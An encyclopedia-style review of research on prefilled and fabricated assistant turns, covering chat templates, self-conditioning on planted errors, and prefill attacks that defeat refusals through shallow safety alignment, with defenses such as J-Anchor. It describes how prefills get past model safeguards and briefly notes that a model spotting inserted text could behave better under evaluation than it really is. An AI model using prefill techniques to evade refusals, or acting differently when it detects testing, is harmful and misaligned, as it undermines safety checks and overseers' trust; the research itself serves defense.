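# Prefilled and Fabricated Assistant Turns: How Language Models Treat Words They Did Not Write

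## What are prefilled and fabricated assistant turns?

A prefilled assistant turn is a chatbot's reply whose opening words someone else has written. The language model behind the chatbot receives those words as the start of its own answer and continues from there. A fabricated assistant turn is a complete earlier message that the conversation attributes to the model, although the model never produced it. Developers use both for routine purposes, such as making a model answer in a fixed format. Researchers use them to put models into situations that rarely arise naturally, and attackers use them to get around a model's training. These uses all work because a chat model receives its earlier replies only as text in its input, so anyone who controls the input controls what the model appears to have said.

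### How a conversation reaches the model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given all the tokens before it. To produce text, software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which only extends documents. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a base model that continues the question "What is the capital of France?" with more questions, about Germany and Italy. Post-training, the next stage, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions.

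Applications store a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with a role. The usual roles are "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model's replies and "system" for standing instructions, and many formats add "tool" for the output of programs. A short piece of code called the chat template joins the messages into one token sequence, with special tokens to mark where each message begins and ends and which role it has. The template then adds the marker that opens an assistant turn, and the model continues from there. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used open-source library, warns that without this marker the model may go on writing the user's message instead of replying to it. The guide explains that language models "continue a sequence of tokens" whether or not they are trained for chat.

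This procedure does not record who wrote each message. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's account of how its models should behave, defines an assistant message as one "sampled from the language model", but it also notes that the application sets the role and that developers may send assistant messages the model never generated. Anthropic's interface for its Claude models does not store the conversation between requests by default, so the developer sends the full history each time. Earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude", according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*. A beta feature lets Anthropic's servers store the conversation outside the model for a few minutes, but the model still receives text.

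The internal state of an ordinary chat model does not record who wrote a token. The numbers the model computes while processing a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they are the same whether the software sampled the word "tea" or a developer typed it. Even the token a model generates to end its reply may not be kept. For its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI (2025) tells developers to replace that token with an ordinary end-of-message marker when they store the reply, so genuine and planted replies have exactly the same form.

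The label "assistant" is therefore the model's main evidence of who wrote a turn, with style and content as the only other clues. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that models openly rejected a wrong claim from their own reasoning far more often when it was repeated under an outside role's label.

### Tea or coffee, as the model sees it

Suppose a user asks a model to choose between tea and coffee, and the model, left alone, picks tea nineteen times out of twenty.

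In the genuine case, the model answers "Tea." and the user asks why. The model receives a single sequence: the question under the user label, "Tea." under the assistant label, the request for a reason under the user label, and the marker that opens a new assistant turn. It can assess whether "Tea." is the kind of answer it would give, but it can't look up whether it gave that answer. Any hidden reasoning behind the first answer is probably gone, at least in gpt-oss, because OpenAI tells developers to drop earlier reasoning once the model has delivered a final answer (reasoning that led to a tool call stays in). So the model has to construct its reason for choosing tea from the transcript.

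A developer can fabricate a turn by replacing the model's answer, "Tea.", with "Coffee." The model's only evidence of the change is that it would rarely give this answer. That evidence is weak, because one in twenty of its genuine answers is also "Coffee.", and the resulting sequence is identical to the fabricated one. If the developer had planted "Tea.", the model would have no evidence at all. A longer message gives the model more to compare, because phrasing, length and punctuation can all be out of character, but a developer who edits a single word of a genuine reply leaves most of those habits intact. The planted message has an end marker, so the model starts a new message after it and can still say there that it prefers tea.

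A prefill takes away part of that freedom. Here the sequence ends inside the assistant's current message, after the words "Coffee, because", with no end marker, so the model cannot delete those words. It can finish the sentence in favor of coffee or change course partway through, and no boundary in the text shows where the prefilled words stop and its own begin. Anthropic uses the word "prefill" only for an assistant message that the developer writes and puts last in the message list.

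In symbols, let $x$ be everything that precedes the response, $y_1,\dots,y_T$ the tokens of the response, and $\theta$ the model's weights. Without a prefill the model produces a response with probability

$$p_\theta(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before position $t$. A prefill of length $k$ fixes the first $k$ tokens to chosen values $a_1,\dots,a_k$, and the model samples only from position $k+1$ on:

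$$y_t = a_t \ \text{ for } t \le k, \qquad y_t \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x, a_1,\dots,a_k, y_{k+1},\dots,y_{t-1}) \ \text{ for } t > k.$$

The weights are the same in both cases, and so is the rule for choosing each new token. When the opening is planted, the product $\prod_{t \le k} p_\theta(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})$, the probability that the model would have opened its reply this way, drops out. Whether that probability is one in two or one in a billion, generation proceeds as if the model had written the opening. The model conditions on $x$ and the planted tokens together, so it can in principle respond to how badly they fit, but the formula has no variable for where the tokens came from.

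Inserted reasoning is a prefill placed in the reasoning that many recent models write before they answer. The model would start partway through reasoning that favors coffee. As Hugging Face explains, a prefill in the visible answer closes the reasoning section before generation starts, whereas a prefill in the reasoning field leaves it open. With the section open, the model can test the planted argument and find it weak, but it is no better able to tell whether it wrote the argument itself.

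Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested these kinds of insertion on low-stakes either/or questions like the one about tea. Their prefills of the visible answer ran to about 25 words and broke off mid-sentence. Their fabricated turns took a complete position and were followed by a fixed request for one final answer. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5, which had chosen indie games over blockbusters on its own, still chose indie games after a planted message praising blockbusters. They kept only questions on which a model made the same choice across seven rewordings, so that a planted answer would contradict a stable choice rather than a random one.

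### On-policy and off-policy text

Researchers call genuine text "on-policy" and inserted text "off-policy". The terms come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its actions. A policy is the rule the system uses to pick those actions. For a language model, the policy is its probability distribution over next tokens. On-policy text is text the model generated in the current conversation. Off-policy text is any other text, whether it came from a person, another model, or the same model in a different conversation.

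Words that a model wrote itself can be off-policy when they are moved to a different conversation. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) took the opening words of a model's answer to a request to describe haggis and placed them at the start of its reply to a vaguer request, to think of any food and explain why it is interesting. The words were off-policy in the new conversation because the model might have been about to discuss something else.

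There is a reason to suspect that post-training makes assistant turns special. In pretraining the model learns to predict every token alike, whoever the speaker, and it never meets the consequences of its own output. Post-training usually singles out one speaker. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), which trains models to reason about images, writes the training loss in a common form:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

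where the mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens in assistant turns and 0 for everything else. User messages and tool outputs still shape the prediction as context, but the model gets no training in producing them. Practice varies on earlier assistant turns: as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes, some developers include all of them in the loss and others only the last. Reinforcement learning draws the line more tightly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, insists that the loss cover only tokens that the model itself produced, and that retrieved passages and tool outputs contribute exactly zero.

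During training, a model learns to write only the assistant's lines, and in reinforcement learning, the lines that count toward its training are the ones it wrote itself. So it may well come to treat any text under the assistant label as its own work.

But early in post-training, the model learns by imitating assistant turns it did not write. The textbook's example is Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe whose first stage used about a million examples, most of them synthetic and drawn from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Even so, when Asvin G. and Lindsey compared successive training stages of the open model OLMo-3, they found that after the imitation stage the model already processed its own text differently from other models' text, but only inside assistant turns. Training a model on one speaker's lines may therefore be enough for it to distinguish that speaker, even if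 someone else wrote the lines.

### Ordinary uses

Most inserted text is harmless, and a good deal of it is useful. The commonest purpose of a prefill is to fix the form of an answer. Anthropic gives a multiple-choice question about the Latin for "ant": the developer prefills the words "The answer is" and an opening bracket, limits the reply to one token, and gets back the letter C. A prefilled curly bracket likewise makes a model go straight to structured data without a preamble, as Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* describes. An instruction can ask for the same thing, but only a prefill guarantees how the response starts. The older guide also suggests prefilling a character's name in brackets, to keep the model in its part during a long role-play. (Anthropic's newer models no longer accept a prefill, though they still accept earlier assistant messages that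 a developer wrote.)

Fabricated turns work well as worked examples. A developer who wants customer reviews sorted into "positive" and "negative" can write a few invented exchanges in which the assistant replies with only the correct label, then add the real review at the end. The model picks up the pattern from these earlier replies, which appear to be its own.

Earlier assistant turns can come from another model without anyone having invented them. The model can change partway through a conversation because of an upgrade, a switch between providers or a fallback when one model is unavailable, and the new model then conditions on replies that another model wrote. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) found measurable changes in performance even when the second model took over only for the final turn. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) studies the same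 situation in AI agents, with one model answering the first part of a conversation and a second model the rest. Ordinary users also encounter these switches. When a safety filter blocks certain requests to Claude Opus 5, Anthropic re-runs the request on a less capable model in the same conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* advises developers whose software switches models to keep sending the whole history, which can include turns from another company's model. For the receiving model, these are like any other fabricated turns, although nobody meant to deceive it.

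Research is the highest-stakes use of these turns. Wang and colleagues list safety evaluations that start a model partway through a misbehaving transcript to see whether it continues, studies of how models report on their own inner states, and AI control. AI control is a family of methods for working safely with a model that may not be trustworthy, in which overseers edit or replace some of its outputs. All three become unreliable if the model can tell that the words are not its own and changes its behavior as a result. For example, a model that stops misbehaving because it has spotted the insertion would look better behaved than it is.

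### Continuation or authorship

There are two quite different explanations for why a model goes on defending a choice of coffee it never made. One is that it is continuing text, as language models do. Asvin G. and Lindsey trace the view of these models as simulators to the pseudonymous writer Janus and the computer scientist Murray Shanahan. On this view, a model can play any character in its training data and has no special tie to the one called Assistant. It would continue the planted line as it would a line in a play, because a speaker who has just said "Coffee, because" usually goes on to praise coffee.

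The alternative is that post-training has changed how the model relates to that character, so that it treats the assistant's words as its own actions. Asvin G. and Lindsey call this enaction. The planted line would then influence the model because the model takes it for something it did, and a sign that the line came from elsewhere should weaken that influence. On the simulator view, such a sign should matter only as far as it changes what the character would plausibly say next.

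## How much do planted mistakes change what a model does next?

A model tends to make more mistakes when its earlier replies appear to contain mistakes, even if someone else planted them. This is called self-conditioning. The clearest evidence comes from a task in which a model keeps a running total while experimenters alter the record of its earlier answers.

### A running total with a rewritten past

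In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user sends one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with only the new total. If "alarm" is paired with 88 and "coach" with −31, the correct replies to those two words are 88 and then 57. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and when the researchers tested looking up and adding separately, the models' accuracy stayed close to perfect over long runs.

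On the combined task, all but the two smallest of the seven open-weight Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested got the first total right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

Some of this is just compounding. A model that is right with probability $p$ at each turn gets through $t$ turns without a mistake with probability $p^t$, so a model with 99% accuracy per turn has only about a 50% chance of getting through 69 turns. But compounding doesn't change the accuracy of each single turn, and Sinha and colleagues found that this also fell as the conversation went on. They counted an update as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one early mistake did not make every later answer count as wrong.

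The decline could come from the growing length of the input, since models often do worse with long inputs, or from the model's own mistakes accumulating in it. Both increase together in a normal conversation, so Sinha and colleagues used fabricated turns to separate them. They replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

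Write $A_t(e)$ for the accuracy at turn $t$ when a share $e$ of the earlier replies is wrong. The loss since the first turn then splits into two parts:

$$A_1 - A_{100}(e) = \underbrace{\big[A_1 - A_{100}(0)\big]}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{\big[A_{100}(0) - A_{100}(e)\big]}_{\text{self-conditioning}}.$$

Past mistakes cannot explain the first bracket because its history contains no errors. The second bracket compares two histories of equal length that differ only in their errors, which rules out length as an explanation.

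Both effects appeared. Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the first turn even when the history had no errors, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose. The error-free history was as artificial as the others, yet models did much better with it than with a faulty one. The additional drop therefore came from the mistakes, not from the presence of replies the models had not written.

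Planting wrong totals changes only the record, since the dictionary and the user's words stay correct. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures of AI agents on three more realistic benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of them resembled self-conditioning. On those benchmarks, however, an early mistake can change the agent's actual situation as well as its record.

### Larger models and thinking models

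When the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 improved with model size, and three models of more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect. But the accuracy of all three still fell steadily as the share of planted errors grew. Sinha and colleagues describe self-conditioning as increasing with size. However, they ran the largest models only 20 to 50 times each, compared with 100 for the smaller ones, so the general pattern is more certain than any ranking among the largest models.

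All of these models had to answer immediately. Qwen3's thinking models, which write out their reasoning before each answer, did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level whatever the error rate, even when every earlier total was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. First, reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the task right, which may weaken its tendency to produce the most likely continuation of the preceding text. Second, the software removes the reasoning of earlier turns from the history, so the model may think about each turn afresh. The researchers found some support for the second reason when they read the models' reasoning and saw that the models did not refer back to their earlier totals. The models didn't need to, because all the user's words were still in the conversation and a model could add them up again from the start.

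The experiment cannot show whether the training or the trimmed history protected the thinking models, because they had both. Follow-up tests on ordinary models help a little. Cutting the history down to the last few turns made Gemma3 12B more accurate for longer, so seeing less of the past protects a model without any new training. Asking Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not protect them. But that test kept their earlier reasoning, including its errors, in the history, because the models stopped reasoning within a few turns when they could not see it. Their stopping was itself a small case of self-conditioning, on format instead of accuracy.

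Mistakes in a model's context can lower its accuracy even when it thinks before answering. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models one or two failed solutions to a problem and asked them to check these before solving the problem themselves. They used problems that strong open models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20%. On the Game of 24, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24, the larger Qwen3 model's accuracy fell much further, from 78% to 43% with one failed solution and to 25% with two. GPT-5 lost about six points on one set of competition problems and almost nothing on another.

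Telling the models outright that the draft solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most of the benchmarks. Even when GPT-OSS-20B had correctly judged the draft to be wrong, it still did far worse than with no draft at all, whereas the Nemotron models largely recovered. Cheng and colleagues also compared the structure of answers on the Game of 24, and found that the new attempts resembled the failed ones more closely than attempts made from scratch did.

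This counts against the first of Sinha and colleagues' explanations, at least as a complete one. If training had stopped Qwen3 from following its context in general, the failed solutions should have done little harm. The tasks probably explain the difference. In the running sum, a thinking model can bypass its earlier answers, while Cheng and colleagues made their models work through the bad solution first.

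Commercial models are also vulnerable when the planted mistake is a wrong answer to the question being asked. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, planted wrong answers as earlier assistant replies and then asked the same question again. On 43 spatial reasoning problems, this cut the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 37% on average. All three got worse, including Gemini, which was allowed to think first. In three small open-weight models tested on six multiple-choice benchmarks, one planted mistake lowered accuracy by 10 to 42%, and five lowered it further, by 24 to 62%. How reliably a model solved a problem on its own was a poor predictor of whether it would still solve it after seeing wrong answers.

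### Irrelevant text and a planted count

When inserted text lowers a model's accuracy, the cause may be the extra material itself rather than any mistakes in it. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) tested this with a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model wrote a running count, copied a code, added two numbers and said whether the code had appeared before. The model was Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off, its own replies stayed in the history, and most conditions had 20 runs on each of two machines. Serval scored each part of a reply separately so that a failure in one part could not hide the results of the others.

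Left alone, the model never lost count in 8,000 steps on either machine. Serval then placed a block of irrelevant prose and made-up codes in front of each new record. The block contained no wrong answers and did not appear in an assistant turn, but the count now failed in all 20 runs on both machines, and roughly two thirds of all lines carried a wrong number. Copying the code and adding the two numbers went on almost as before, with errors on fewer than 1% of records either way. (Serval does not rule out a modest effect there.)

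Because of that result, showing that planted mistakes caused a drop requires a comparison with error-free text of the same length. Sinha and colleagues include one, their error-free history. Nam and colleagues mostly compare a conversation containing wrong answers with no earlier conversation, so some of the drop they report could come from the added turns. Probably little of it does, because the models' wrong answers were so often the planted ones, and irrelevant text would not produce that pattern.

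Serval also planted a mistake in the model's own history by changing the count in one of its replies, around step 100, to a number ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false number, and its count was still exactly ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. When each later message began with a reminder of the true count, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

This confirms that a model will build on a number under the assistant label without checking it, even when one false entry breaks a sequence of about a hundred correct ones. But the finding is narrower than self-conditioning. The model carried one mistake forward rather than making new ones, and under Sinha and colleagues' scoring rule, each later count would be a correct update. Serval also points out that the instructions asked the model to carry the previous count forward, which it did, starting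 from a wrong count.

A last experiment tested whether a correction could overcome the history while irrelevant text kept arriving over 200 steps. Without reminders, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs. It failed in none when an exact reminder came before every message, and in 19 when neutral filler of the same length replaced the reminder. A single reminder just after the first mistake was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received it, only four stayed right to the end, and in five the count never became right again.

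In the ledger, failures to recognize repeated codes became more common after step 200, and part of that increase remained when Serval looked only at stretches with no earlier error of any kind. The rate rose from about 0.1% to a little over 1% per step. Some late failures on long tasks therefore seem unrelated to earlier ones. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it rests on five late errors per machine, but it agrees with the length effect that Sinha and colleagues found in an error-free history.

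The two studies reached different results on whether a model can keep track of a number over a hundred turns because their tasks differed. The running sum requires a lookup and a two-digit addition every turn, while Serval's count only goes up by one. Serval tested the planted count and the reminders on one small model and one artificial task, with the model's thinking turned off, so the results are weak evidence of how larger models would respond.

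### Inferring a careless speaker

A wrong total makes the next addition less accurate, even though the sum is no harder than before. The most natural explanation is that mistakes cluster in the text models learn to predict. Some writers are less careful than others, so a passage that already has errors is likely to have more.

An early example is Codex, the model introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which wrote more faulty code when the code in its prompt contained subtle bugs, although it was capable of better. As *Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes, larger versions wrote more correct code overall, but the gap between buggy and clean prompts widened, as one would expect if they were better at imitating buggy programs. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered yes-or-no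 questions wrongly and supported their answers with false claims. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of them as false and GPT-4 recognized 87%.

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a language model infers what sort of author probably wrote the text so far and continues as that author would. To illustrate this, Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 invented documents by three types of author with different beliefs, without labeling which type had written each document. A simple classifier reading the network's internal state partway through a document still identified the type of author with 98% accuracy.

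Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, had already given the idea a mathematical form. If $x$ is the text so far, $y$ is what comes next and $c$ is some hidden property of the document, the prediction is an average over the possible values of $c$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid x, c)\, p(c \mid x).$$

Here $c$ is how careful the speaker is. Each reply in the history changes $p(c \mid x)$, which changes the prediction for the next reply.

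A toy calculation shows how quickly this can happen. The numbers are invented and do not describe any real model. Suppose there are only two kinds of speaker, a careful one who gets 2% of answers wrong and a careless one who gets 50% wrong, and that before the conversation starts the odds are 95 to 5 that the speaker is careful. The expected error rate is then

$$0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.50 = 0.044,$$

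or 4.4%. Of that 0.044, careless speakers account for 0.025. So if the first answer is wrong, the chance that the speaker is careless jumps from 5% to $0.025 / 0.044 \approx 57\%$, and the expected error rate for the next answer becomes

$$0.57 \times 0.50 + 0.43 \times 0.02 \approx 0.29.$$

A second mistake all but settles the matter.

| Mistakes seen so far | Chance that the speaker is careless | Expected error rate for the next answer |
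|---|---|---|
| None (before any answer) | 5% | 4.4% |
| One | 57% | 29% |
| Two | 97% | 49% |

In this example, the predictor now predicts worse answers from this speaker, and a model that writes what it predicts will produce them. This happens even though the questions are no harder and the predictor is still able to answer them.

If this is roughly right, the model should still have the underlying ability, and an experiment with a chess-playing language model suggests that it does. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), the model played some games from positions reached by 20 random moves. Adding a "skill vector", a direction associated with stronger players, to its internal activations raised its win rate in these games by a factor of up to 2.6. One possible explanation given in the paper is that the model predicts the moves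 of weak players after a random opening. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) gives a single Bayesian account of such interventions and ordinary prompts, treating both as ways to change what a model infers about its context.

The same reasoning explains why self-conditioning doesn't lessen in larger models. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning and learning from examples in a prompt both come from producing the most likely continuation, which larger models are better at. A model that can learn a format from three worked examples can also learn to make mistakes from three wrong totals.

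The two-speaker version is too simple to fit the data closely. Over a 100-turn history, it predicts a sharp drop in accuracy at around 18 wrong answers, where the speaker goes from almost certainly careful to almost certainly careless. Sinha and colleagues saw a steadier decline. Allowing for many degrees of carelessness removes the sharp drop, because the expected error rate then roughly follows the error rate in the history.

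Carelessness also doesn't explain which mistakes models make. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a speaker who is only careless should pick the planted option in about a third of their wrong answers. After five planted repetitions, the seven open-weight models that Nam and colleagues tested on such questions chose it in 65 to 94% of their wrong answers. Either the models were copying, or they had inferred a speaker who believes that particular answer, not just a careless one. Andreas's invented authors were speakers with beliefs of this kind, which stayed consistent whether or not they were true.

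None of this requires the model to believe that it wrote the earlier replies. The calculation assumes only that a single speaker gives all the answers and that past answers help predict the next one. A model can make that inference equally well whether it takes the replies for its own or treats "assistant" as a character in a transcript. Nobody told Codex that the buggy code was its own work. So self-conditioning, though strong, doesn't show whether models regard planted turns as their own. A better test would keep the mistake the same and change only whether it appears in the user's turn or the assistant's.

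## Why can inserted text weaken a model's refusals?

A model that reliably refuses a harmful request may answer it when someone else has written the first words of its reply. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, found that these prefills defeated refusals in all the major open-weight models of the time. The usual explanation is that safety training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse, mostly changes how a reply begins. It therefore does little to stop the model from continuing a harmful reply whose opening is already written.

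### Safety training and the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed this explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which appeared at the 2025 ICLR conference. They called the problem shallow safety alignment. They began by observing that refusals are formulaic. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of Llama-2-7B opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

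They then tried such openings on base models, which have had no safety training. Without a prefill, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When its reply began with a prefilled refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. For Gemma's base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1% and 14%. Pretraining alone teaches a model to continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can make a model look safe by changing only the first few words of its replies.

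To see whether real chat models had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each one with its base model, token by token. They paired each instruction $x$ with a harmful answer $y$, gave both models the instruction and the first $k-1$ tokens of the answer, and measured how far their predictions for token $k$ differed. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_k = \sum_{v} p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})},$$

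where $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models predict the same thing. In both the Llama and the Gemma pair, the divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Partway into a harmful answer, the chat model was predicting roughly what a model with no safety training would predict. As the researchers prefilled more of the answer, the chat models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

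Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence dropped from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 later. They also tried to force the two models apart by lowering, at every step, the scores of tokens that the base model favored more than the chat model did. The success rate of a four-token prefill fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. This result fits the diagnosis, but the change applied at every position, so it doesn't show that the later positions were the problem. The penalized tokens were also mostly punctuation and formatting, which makes it harder to say why the change worked.

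*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) gives more direct evidence on position. Kwon prefilled the replies of a small Qwen model and added to its activations a direction that tracks how harmful a request is. Adding it over the first half of a short reply, including the prefilled words, restored refusals in 42% of cases, as many as adding it over the whole reply. Adding it over only the second half restored refusals in 6% of cases, and adding it at only the first position did so in 9%. Refusal seems to depend on an early stretch of the reply that is longer than a single token.

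### Why the training stops early

Qi and colleagues suggest that training rarely teaches a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. When a model learns by imitation, its examples come from people, who don't normally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own replies, and once its replies to harmful requests nearly always open with a refusal, it rarely learns from replies that open badly.

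Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add that the later words of a refusal change the model little even when they are in the training data. The training loss for one token is $-\log p(y_t)$. Its gradient with respect to the model's raw scores is the predicted distribution minus a 1 at the correct token, and its length is at most $\sqrt{2}\,(1 - p(y_t))$. If the base model already gives the next word of a refusal a probability of 99%, the update is tiny. Only the opening, which the base model would not have chosen, produces a large update.

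Their proof assumes that the model predicts the next token with near-certainty, but real models are much less certain. When Lyu and colleagues measured two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few tokens but settled at around one half. At that probability, the model still learns something from the later tokens, so near-certainty can be only part of the reason.

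Training can also make alignment less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100 and made models more resistant to prefills. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) found that training a model to reason about safety kept it far from its base model throughout the reply. But Lyu and colleagues found that a reply could still turn harmful after many tokens of refusal, which suggests that the direction of the most recent text matters as well as the opening.

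### Restoring the refusal signal

Inserted text cannot change how the model has read the request, because the request comes first. Kwon tested a Qwen model that refused every harmful request without a prefill but only 3% of them with one. A classifier applied to the model's activations at the end of the prompt still rated the requests it answered as just as harmful as those it normally refused. Recognizing harm and refusing are partly separate inside a model. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, strengthening the internal signal for refusal tends to produce refusals without changing the model's judgment of whether the request is harmful.

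If a model tends to refuse before the inserted text but not after it, carrying that tendency forward should restore the refusal. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) built a defense that does roughly this. They used the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates how a change at one layer of a model would affect the words it eventually produces. They used it to find directions in the activations associated with refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and another direction associated with words such as "illegal" and "harmful". They scaled the scores for these directions so that harmless requests average zero.

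In 383 successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal score fell from 1.57 to 0.72 over a short prefill, while the harmfulness score fell only from 1.55 to 1.30. As the model then wrote its own words, refusal averaged 0.23, close to the harmless baseline, and harmfulness averaged 1.15. In the 189 failed attacks, refusal stayed at 1.58.

J-Anchor takes its reference point, or anchor, from the role token, the word in the chat template that labels the turn as the assistant's. Because that token comes before the inserted text, an attacker who controls only the prefill cannot alter the scores there. The defense sets a target for each refusal direction,

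$$z^{*} = \rho \, \max(r_{\text{role}},\, h_{\text{role}}),$$

where $r_{\text{role}}$ and $h_{\text{role}}$ are the refusal and harmfulness scores at the role token and $\rho$ is a strength setting. Whenever the refusal score drops too low, in the inserted text or in the model's own continuation, the defense adds enough of that direction to reach the target. A gate switches it off for requests with low scores at the role token.

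Yang and colleagues tested four open-weight models, with thinking turned off in the two Qwen models. Each cell below gives the percentage without the defense and then with it. The harmful requests come from the StrongREJECT benchmark, and the harmless ones come from XSTest and OKTest, two sets of safe questions that can sound dangerous.

| Model | Harmful answers, short prefill | Harmful answers, 500-token prefill | Harmless requests refused, XSTest | Harmless requests refused, OKTest |
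|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.2 → 1.0 | 90.4 → 0.3 | 7.6 → 7.6 | 22.0 → 23.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7 → 0.0 | 92.3 → 0.0 | 12.0 → 16.0 | 22.7 → 26.7 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 77.3 → 0.3 | 91.7 → 0.0 | 6.0 → 6.4 | 11.7 → 17.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.7 → 3.8 | 90.7 → 11.5 | 4.0 → 5.6 | 11.0 → 11.7 |

The defense seems to worsen responses to harmless requests only slightly, except perhaps on Gemma. When a second AI judge scored the same tests, Gemma's refusals rose from 9.2% to 15.6% on XSTest and from 3.0% to 11.7% on OKTest. Under that judge, scores on two sets of math problems stayed within about three points of the undefended models' scores. None of the harmless requests included a prefill, so the effect on developers who use prefills for ordinary purposes is unknown.

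The result is weaker evidence for the explanation than the table suggests. Yang and colleagues also pushed the activations in random directions under the same rule. On three of the four models, many attacks still succeeded (between 35% and 50% with the short prefill), so the direction clearly mattered. On Gemma, however, the random push cut harmful answers to 0.3%, almost as low as J-Anchor did. Perhaps any large disturbance in Gemma breaks the harmful continuation. Kwon saw something similar in Qwen, where overwriting the activations at the start of the reply brought refusals back to 100%, even when the replacement activations came from harmless requests.

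J-Anchor also makes the refusal signal stronger than it originally was, rather than just restoring it, and it uses the model's recognition of harm to do so. The setting $\rho$ was 2 on Gemma and 3 on the other models, so the target was at least double the original refusal score. Without the harmfulness score in the formula, between 31% and 44% of long prefills succeeded against Llama, compared with at most 2.5% for the full method.

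### Commitment or a bypassed refusal

A prefill might work because the model treats the opening as its own statement and stays consistent with it. Or it might work simply because the reply is already past the point where the model usually refuses. One way to test this is to give the model a second chance to refuse while leaving the inserted words in its turn. It should keep complying under the first explanation and refuse under the second.

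Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, gave models a second chance to refuse. They left the harmful text in place and added another copy of the template tokens that open an assistant turn. After 500 tokens of harmful text, Gemma 2 9B refused at most about 1% of requests on each of four benchmarks. With the repeated template tokens, it refused between 79% and 94%. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than a quarter of requests after 100 tokens of harmful text, but with the repeated template tokens its refusal rate returned to above 95%, even after 500 tokens of harmful text.

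Much of the decision to refuse seems to happen at the template tokens. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that chat models rely too heavily on the template between the request and the reply when deciding whether to refuse. Zhang and colleagues could tell harmful replies from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy using the activations at the repeated tokens, and the difference became clearer as the reply grew longer. More harmful text gave the model more reason to stop, whereas a long prefill should have been harder to abandon if each harmful sentence increased the model's commitment.

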